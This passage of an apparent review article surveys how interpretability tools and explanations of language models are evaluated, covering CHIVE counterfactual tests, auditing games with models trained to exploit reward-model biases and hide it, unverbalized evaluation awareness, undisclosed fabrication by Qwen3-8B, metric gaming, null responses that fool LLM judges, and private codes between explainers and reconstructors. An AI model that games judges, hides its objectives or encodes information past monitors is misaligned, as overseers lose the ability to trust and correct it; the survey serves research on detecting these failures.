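Earlier tests asked readers to predict the model's answer to the same input the explanation was about. Readers can succeed at this just because the explanation contains the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners are prone to when they push too hard. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the choice of "exhaustion" but contains little else. The paper estimates that about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset, and about 97% in another, leaked the answer in this way.

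Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault, since a good explanation often mentions its conclusion. They adjust for it instead. A simulator, which is a language model that plays the reader, makes three predictions of the target model's answer, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of the uplift in the leaking group and the uplift in the other group, with equal weight for each:

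$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{uplift}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{uplift}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

| Group | Explanations | Right from the input alone | Right from both | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | +0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 90 | +0.30 |

The raw uplift of 0.30 comes entirely from explanations that contain the answer. The others made the simulator slightly worse. LAS is (0.40 − 0.10)/2, or 0.15. The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but doesn't remove it, because the leaking group still gets half the weight.

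Counterfactual inputs are a more thorough remedy because the reader has to apply the explanation to a new case. For example, a reader might see an explanation of the model's answer about eagles and have to predict its answer about penguins, which the explanation can't simply restate.

### CHIVE

Most counterfactual tests of explanations plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and check whether the model's answer changes without it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours with more varied causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviours in responses to mostly real user prompts and tests what causes them:

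1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour it writes a yes-or-no question that a separate model can answer from a single response. The question then stays fixed.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
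4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and only investigations with at least 8 points out of 10 remain.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference. The model had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

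Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers only from the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard edits with effects in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so many labels would have depended on chance if they had used a single cut-off at 30. The false claims are not obviously false, since the agent had selected each edit as worth testing.

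Further filters removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or a second run did not reproduce the effect. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained. An investigation costs about $1.90.

In the baseline condition of the test of interpretability tools, Claude Opus 4.8 receives only the transcript and a claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the other conditions, it can also make up to five calls to one tool. With an activation oracle, it can ask questions about a chosen part of the transcript. With the other two tools, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call and receives either NLA explanations or the labels of the 15 most active sparse-autoencoder features at each token. Claude can't change the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

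The table gives the AUC for Opus 4.8 and two other predictors on the Gemma claims.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with a target that reasons before it answers, and with the unfiltered claims. Changing the number of calls or tokens moved the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the baseline. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without improving the predictions. These checks make a large benefit unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

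The predictor did use the tools. With the NLA, it changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

This may be because the NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. A judge searched the explanations the predictor had requested for explicit statements of the form "X causes Y", and found one for only 3 (0.6%) of the 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. When the judge read the explanations at every token, the figure rose to only 1.2%. Vaguer supporting clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUC by only 0.001,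 so almost everything useful in them was already apparent from the transcript.

When the explanations don't state a cause, the predictor has to guess from what they do mention, which can mislead it. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user had not named, and it chose "xqc", whose only source in the prompt was a default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would not matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In another case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. None of the explanations mentioned this limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that a reminder about what chatbots do would change the recommendation.

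### Tests in which the tools helped

The same kinds of tool have done well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden objective and an auditor tries to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that grade outputs during training). One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

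An NLA helped auditing agents that had no access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and found explanations that referred to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not help reliably. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

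The NLA's own training data contained none of the documents about the invented study, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and so inherited what that model had learned from them. It may therefore have supplied the phrase "reward model biases" from its own weights when an activation represented something vaguer. This possibility matters for judging whether the explanation is faithful to the activation, but not for an auditor who only wants to discover the secret. Agents that could search the documents did well without the NLA, and adding it gave no further benefit. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

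Secret-word tests are simpler auditing games. In their earlier paper on activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues tested the word-guessing models described above, and the oracle did far better than earlier interpretability methods. They also tested models that follow coded instructions in the prompt without revealing them, where the oracle's lead was smaller (59% against 52%). Some methods that use only the model's text also do well on these tasks, such as making the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best such method on two of three tasks.

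Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA can extract information from an ordinary model that the model fails to report when asked. They used three attributes that help to predict the next word but that chat assistants seldom have to name:

- the age group of a blog's author
- the period in which a book was written, between 1700 and 1920
- the native language of somebody writing in English, out of nine

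Texts that state or directly imply the answer were removed. Qwen3-8B then guessed each attribute either from the text or from NLA explanations of activations at several points in the text. Across 32 wordings of the question, it was nearly always more accurate with the explanations, even though the NLA's only input was Qwen3-8B's own activations. CHIVE did not find this improvement over the text alone.

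This result doesn't show that any reader would benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the text or the explanations. It is also unclear whether Qwen3-8B or the NLA infers the author's background. The NLA first learned to write from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it could have learned to make that inference from features of style that Qwen3-8B represents but does not connect with age or nationality.

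In a second test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen3-8B fabricated the missing record without disclosing this. NLA explanations of the fabricated passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm only about 1% of the time. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

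### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers make models for auditing games by training them on one narrow behaviour, which can leave content in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. To find a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active at the start of the assistant's turn but absent from the conversation. There is no such anomaly with a natural behaviour. The words "max" and "min" caused the randomNum mistake, for example, but they were in the prompt, so an auditor would expect to find them in the activations.

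Researchers often mix ordinary conversations into the training data to make the traces of narrow training less obvious. These conversations made up 90% of the data for the secret-word models. Narrow training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B had no special training when the NLA revealed authors' attributes.

The kind of question probably matters more. One activation could hold the author's native language or the secret word, but CHIVE's questions are about whether changing one part of the prompt would change something in the response. An activation at "max" might represent an upper limit without containing anything about what the model would have done with "a" instead.

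A test by Bazzani and Mossing supports this. They give Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge reads the NLA's explanation of the last square and estimates whether the mark caused the model's wrong answer. To check the estimate, they remove the mark, after which the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Their improvements to the NLA raised most of its other scores on the same target model, but not this one. The score for the age of blog authors did not improve either, so the lack of improvement is not limited to counterfactual questions.

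Karvonen and colleagues offer three reasons why an NLA might leave out useful information. The information may not be in the activation, it may be there but contribute too little to reconstruction, or training may reward reporting it but not yet have taught the NLA to do so. How longer training changes each score gives some indication of the reason. They add that causal information may lie in the model's weights or circuits. They suggest training the tools on CHIVE's data. If a tool still could not beat the transcript, that would strengthen the case that the activations lack the information. Nobody yet knows how well any method could do without running the edits, so the gap between 0.81 and a perfect score does not measure what the tools missed.

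The tests also differ in the strength of the reader. CHIVE's predictors were among the best models available and could already infer a lot from the transcript, whereas Qwen3-8B, which benefited from the NLA in the tests on authors, could not. CHIVE's null result is therefore most relevant to auditors who already have a strong model to read transcripts, as the leading laboratories do.

One possible defence of the tools is that they are for suggesting hypotheses, which experiments can then decide between. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the English prompt that got a Russian answer. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses, ten times each. The NLA's hypothesis was among the first three at least 60% of the time in every case, and usually 100% of the time.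 There were only four cases, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. But the result means that, to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, a tool has to suggest a cause that a good model would not have guessed.

### Checking a measure without knowing the truth

Auditors most want to use these tools on questions for which no clean experiment exists, such as whether a model silently suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handled this by varying conditions that should affect the suspicion. They measured suspicion with the any-of-50 rule described above, as the share of transcripts in which at least one NLA explanation mentions a test. They then made three predictions.

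Suspicion should be higher on evaluations than in real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for ordinary coding transcripts. On seven of those ten, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed no suspicion in its output.

The measure should also rise when researchers strengthen the model's representation of being tested and fall when they weaken it. They computed a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt that mentions testing and a matched prompt that does not. Adding this direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they sampled, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

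Finally, suspicion should fall when the prompts look more realistic. Claude rewrote prompts to make them more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across eleven evaluations, measured suspicion was the same or lower for the rewritten prompts, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

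This agreement shows that the NLA does not mention tests at random or at a constant rate. But the three results are not equally strong evidence of a belief. The steering experiment adds a representation of testing to the layer that the NLA reads, so it mainly shows that the NLA reports the concept when it is present. Šekrst and Geld's objection that the activations may represent only the prompt's style still applies to the other two comparisons.

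Directional agreement also doesn't make the measure's absolute value meaningful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a value of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. A single mention flags a transcript, so the percentage depends on how many tokens they check. The measure is suitable for comparing evaluations or conditions.

Agreement on averages also does not show that the measure is right about a particular transcript. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA measure indicated such a suspicion. Random sampling of tokens explains part of the gap, but even the explanations at tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers still prefer the NLA to the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because a follow-up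 question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole text and because a deceptive model might lie.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a stricter test with a label for every prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, and in none when it stated that the conversation was not.

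They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.632 for the best activation-oracle question, 0.661 for the best probe, and 0.717 for the best version of a method that translates activations into likely words. On one set, none of these was clearly better than guessing. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, and their sign is an imperfect label, since it responds much more to exam-like formats than to suspicious requests. Still, the sign moved as expected in every condition on HarmBench, while the tools' predictions of it for single prompts were unreliable. A tool could pass all three of the NLA paper's tests and still be unreliable on single prompts.

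### Models that explain their own behaviour

A self-explanation can be wrong even when a model reasons at length before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

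CHIVE was used to train models to predict the effects of edits. After one of its own responses, the model is given a claim about an edit's effect and answers yes or no. The measured outcome determines the correct answer. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, was trained on claims from investigations it had carried out on itself.

The training carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user describes a moral dilemma and adds an opinion about who is at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would change without the opinion. Afterwards it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and in 9% of those where it did not. The larger model also improved but gave that answer far too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where its verdict did change.

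On new CHIVE claims, both trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it from the transcript alone, with AUCs within 0.03 of Opus's.

Karvonen and colleagues found that models were no better than an outside model at predicting their own behaviour, despite having access to their own internal state. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen3-8B, then repeated the test with claims about Llama. Li and colleagues did find an advantage with the same two models, but on the narrower question of whether a planted hint had changed an answer. With varied behaviours, both models may need most of the training just to learn what the target tends to do.

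*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a large advantage. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. Some of the training uses CHIVE's method, and the reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the observer's probability and the outcome. If a behaviour occurs in 80% of responses to an edited prompt and the observer predicts 60%, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04.

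The table gives the mean AUC on five tests, which include detecting flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Other models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

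The last row is the evidence for privileged access, since its models had the same training data but different weights. But they also did much worse than an outside model without that training, so something other than the lack of access must have hurt them. The gap of more than 0.2 therefore overstates the value of sharing weights. Counterfactual training helped mainly when the observer reasoned before answering. With that reasoning, the training stage that included it raised the mean AUC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model's 0.822.

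All of these tests use yes-or-no questions, and the observer's free-form answers remain untested. Prose explanations have been harder to improve. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their models to write out the causes of a behaviour and the edits that would demonstrate them. After this training, the larger model was better at citing a planted hint as the reason for its answer only when the hint had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model did not improve.

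They then measured uplift by having five simulators of different strengths predict CHIVE claims with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models gave no uplift. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that often did not occur. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that self-explanations did help readers predict a model's behaviour when it classified rows of structured data. Such tasks have a fixed list of possible causes, whereas a model explaining a strange answer in an ordinary conversation has to find the cause in pages of text.

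## What happens when a metric becomes a training target

Researchers also use many of these scores as training rewards. NLAs train on reconstruction error, and other explainers train on a judge's grades or on the measured effects of edits. A high score is then weaker evidence that an explanation is good, because training reinforces any text that raises the score, including text that exploits the score's mistakes. This effect is easiest to measure in machine translation, where people can rate the translations independently.

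### Training a translation model on a metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, gave ordinary translation models a second round of training on one metric at a time. For each source sentence *x* with reference *y*, the model proposes several translations *ŷ*, and training reduces the expected loss

$$\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where Δ is small when the metric gives *ŷ* a high score. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a translation that scores 0.70 and 0.4 to one that scores 0.90, the expected score is 0.78. Training raises it by shifting probability to the second translation, whether or not that translation is really better.

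The table shows how much each score had changed by the time the target metric peaked during English–German training. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Trained on | Target metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

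The fall in BLEU after training on COMET may only mean that the model paraphrased more, but training on BLEURT badly damaged the model. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German text praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT compares a translation only with the reference, and it scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call texts that score well against unrelated references universal translations. BARTScore had them too, and after German–English training on that metric, the model often just repeated "Mallorca!"

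The hotel text probably comes from the training data, which contained many reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable". The translation model could therefore produce such text easily, and BLEURT's high scores reinforced it. BLEURT caused no such collapse in any of the three language pairs that translated into English, so testing only those pairs would not have revealed the problem.

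### Choosing translations with a metric

A metric can distort results without any training. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a system samples a set *C* of translations, and a metric *u* picks the one that is most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C} u(y,y')$$

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared the ones they chose with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Choosing with MetricX reduced the average MetricX error from 1.58 to 0.66. XCOMET-XXL, a related metric not used in the choice, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

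Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They generally rated the translations chosen by a single metric no better than the greedy ones. In a few cases, such as Chinese–English with MetricX, they rated the chosen translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly higher. A different metric of the same general type is therefore not an independent check.

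In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the Chinese text says the seller hasn't sent it yet but can do so in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock. MBR decoding with MetricX compares the samples only with one another, so it can select a fluent mistake that many of them share. Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest those gains came mainly from fluency, which newer models no longer lack. Their study had only one rater per translation, so individual ratings may be unreliable.

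Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They chose among 20 English–Chinese translations of each sentence, with these results:

| Chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Training on each metric raised that metric's score and lowered the other two. A gain of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that interference makes this estimate too high. COMET and chrF still changed in the same direction on about 63% of sentences, so the disagreement came from a minority.

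The same thing happened with language-model judges. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. The researchers trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs, selected from 10 million using a metric. The model scored best on whichever metric was used for selection, but most other metrics also improved over random selection, so much of the gain was probably real. The universal translations show that a flawed metric can still do great damage indirectly if training optimizes hard enough for it.

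### Empty answers that satisfy a judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested how highly an LLM judge can score a text with no useful content. Its "null model" returns the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with the benchmark's length correction, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. These results would have put it among the top models of the time. The researchers designed the response to cheat, so the result shows that the weakness exists, but not that ordinary training would lead a model to exploit it.

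Much simpler texts can also fool a judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that had to decide whether answers were correct. GPT-4o accepted responses that consisted only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the words "Thought process:" in 60–90% of cases. A model could easily find a response this short by chance during training. The paper also presents judges that did much better after being trained to resist such responses, and all of the models that failed are now old. A researcher who plans to use a judge's grades as a reward for explanations can run the same check with little effort by submitting empty explanations and one fixed explanation for every activation.

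### How explanations change during NLA training

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models with the standard reconstruction reward and evaluated them every 100 updates. They combined assertion risk *R* (the share of claims that the source text doesn't support) and the number of writing defects per explanation *D* into one index, relative to their values at the start of joint training:

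$$I(t) = \frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

The index rose along with the fraction of variance explained (FVE). The correlation between them was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. The index also combines assertion risk with writing defects, and most of its rise comes from worse writing. Writing defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, roughly doubling, while assertion risk was already high at the start and rose by at most 11 percentage points.

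Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily, but in their Claude NLAs the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two studies used different target models, judges and definitions of a bad claim, so it isn't clear which of these explains their different results. According to Lek and colleagues, Zhang and Turner also found that claims became less plausible during training.

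Reconstruction can improve without the writing getting worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward to reduce the influence of very large errors. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the explanations were much better written at the same FVE. Flow-NLA, which uses a different reward, also had fewer writing defects.

Usefulness does improve, mainly at the beginning. In the runs by Lek and colleagues, the score for distinguishing similar texts, such as the two about Alice and Bob, rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 and levelled off after roughly 200 of 1,600 updates. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar pattern over 500 iterations, averaged across 12 runs. All of their evaluations improved in the first 100 iterations and then diverged:

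- Finding a secret word and detecting a concept that researchers had added to the activations kept improving for most of training.
- Estimating a blogger's age and detecting the influence of a hint stayed flat.
- Dating a book and describing how the model solved a maths problem got worse, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

In the maths test, Qwen3-8B has to answer without writing out any reasoning. A judge then checks whether the NLA's explanation mentions a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". Each explanation is limited to 150 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training continues, details that contribute more to reconstruction replace details that help an auditor.

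In the extreme case, an explanation would simply copy the input text. Bazzani and Mossing tried an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. This NLA reached an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached 0.64. An explanation can therefore get much of its score by copying, without interpreting anything. The 12-position NLA did about as well as the ordinary one on most of the other evaluations, so copying had not yet done obvious harm.

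### Rewarding true or grounded claims

If reconstruction does not reward truth, an obvious remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the source text and four sampled continuations and give it a score *s* from 1 to 9. They added this term to the reconstruction reward:

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

A score of 9 adds *β* to the reward, and a score of 1 subtracts *β* from it. The value of *β* was chosen so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

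An earlier NLA, penalised for false claims throughout training, made fewer of them largely because its explanations became vague, as in its description of the Korean announcement. A vague claim can score better than a specific one even if the judge gives vague claims almost no credit. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a false detail loses 2 and a safe generality earns 0.1. A detail with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 points on average, which is less than the generality earns. The detail does better only if its chance of being right exceeds 70%, and few of an NLA's specific claims are that reliable.

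Bazzani and Mossing therefore added the reward only for the last 50 iterations of training. Claim accuracy improved substantially, and the vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts added to the activations. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both provided the reward and graded claim accuracy. The instructions for the two tasks differed, but some of the improvement may still be due to metric interference, and grading with a different judge would be a better test.

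Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding grounding, which measures whether changing a claim affects the reconstruction. The first kept only the best samples for further training, and the second used reinforcement learning with a reward for each grounded clause. Both raised the reward, but a separate audit of single claims found almost no change in the share that were grounded. It was 2.1% for the original NLA, 2.5% with the first method and 2.0% with the second, all within the margin of error.

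The reward applied to clauses, and the NLA had learned to control where each clause began and ended by merging and rearranging its sentences. If an explanation puts the topic and an invented name in one clause, changing that clause affects the reconstruction because of the topic, but the reward also reinforces the name.

Choosing among finished explanations did not help much either. When a judge picked the most truthful of five samples, the rate of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because the samples seldom included a mostly true explanation.

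### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they can develop a private code in which false wording carries information that only that reconstructor has learned to use. If the verbalizer writes "market" whenever an activation has a certain property, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild that property from "market", even if the input text doesn't mention a market.

Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the first three slots, so it couldn't contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she is at a market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell, but the explanation still scored 0.94 for reconstruction. The table shows how far the score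 fell when Dingeto changed one word at a time.

| Word in the explanation | True? | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
| shell | no | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. It depended most on "paint", although the activation could not have contained the activity. Codes like these appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the slots with these codes, the share of words that the reconstruction relied on exceeded the share of true words by 0.30 to 0.80.

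One test for hidden codes is to change an explanation's wording but keep its meaning. Reconstruction should then get worse only if it relies on particular words or their order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, translated them into French and shuffled the bullet points. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs.

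In Dingeto's test of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, paraphrasing also lowered the score only slightly, while shuffling the words removed most of it. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's result, because shuffling bullet points, unlike shuffling words, leaves the sentences readable.

These tests can miss the kind of code in the story about Mia. A paraphrase might change "market" to "bazaar", and a French translation would change it to "marché", but both keep the false claim, so the reconstructor might still recover the information. Passing the tests is good evidence against codes in spelling, word choice or order, but much weaker evidence against codes made of false statements.

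A stricter test replaces the reconstructor with one that has never trained on the verbalizer's output. Dingeto found that this reduced the share of words in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected the new reconstructor's output, so it was not simply a worse model. The test is harder to run on a real NLA because nobody can write true descriptions of ordinary activations to train the second reconstructor, as researchers can for the artificial stories.

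The artificial setting may also encourage codes, because the template requires a word for every slot, including the two that the activation can't fill, and those words are free to carry other information. But Dingeto found a similar pattern on real text with Pythia-160M, a small language model. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the context words that the verbalizer named, and only 6% of the words were true.

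Training for Anthropic's NLAs starts from readable summaries, which probably helps keep the explanations readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce hidden codes in their NLAs too.

Codes arise unintentionally, but a person or model can also deliberately edit an explanation to be false and still get a high reconstruction score.

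### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to evaluate with a metric that wasn't used in training. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 on single translations, and using either one to choose translations distorted the other's scores. A word-matching metric such as chrF has different weaknesses, but it also penalises good paraphrases, so a fall in chrF is hard to interpret. For NLAs, the equivalent precaution is to use a different kind of test. Both Lek and colleagues and the pair Bazzani and Mossing noticed the problems in later training only because they used evaluations that were not part of the reward.

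Researchers can also correct the affected metric. Pombal and colleagues train a model to predict its scores from several other metrics, using translations that the affected metric did not influence. They then replace the real scores with the predicted ones, which ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. Applying this method to explanations would require several reasonably independent scores for the same text, which few studies have.

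Combining metrics in the reward makes it harder to exploit any one of them, though it would not remove an error that they all share. Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET. The entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references and the value expected if all 3,003 sentences differ. Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics produced significantly better human ratings than greedy decoding.

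A second reconstructor serves a similar purpose for NLAs, but it addresses only private codes. It would not penalise invented details that do not affect the reconstruction, and most false details in NLA explanations seem to be of this kind. A short period of supervision late in training does penalise them, but the judge can check only claims about the text, and longer training with the same reward would probably bring back the vagueness.

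The standard training method already includes a penalty for drifting from plain language. If *V* is the current verbalizer, *V₀* is the verbalizer before joint training and *r* is the reconstruction reward, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V}\left[r(h,z)-\beta\log\frac{V(z\mid h)}{V_0(z\mid h)}\right]$$

An explanation that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start of training incurs a penalty of *β* log 100. Yan et al. had success in translation with a related method, which mixes the metric with the ordinary training loss. The penalty discourages gibberish and keeps explanations close to their original style, but it does not make them accurate. An NLA that starts with implausible statements can keep the penalty low by continuing to make them. The penalty also did not stop the decline in writing quality that Lek et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. observed.

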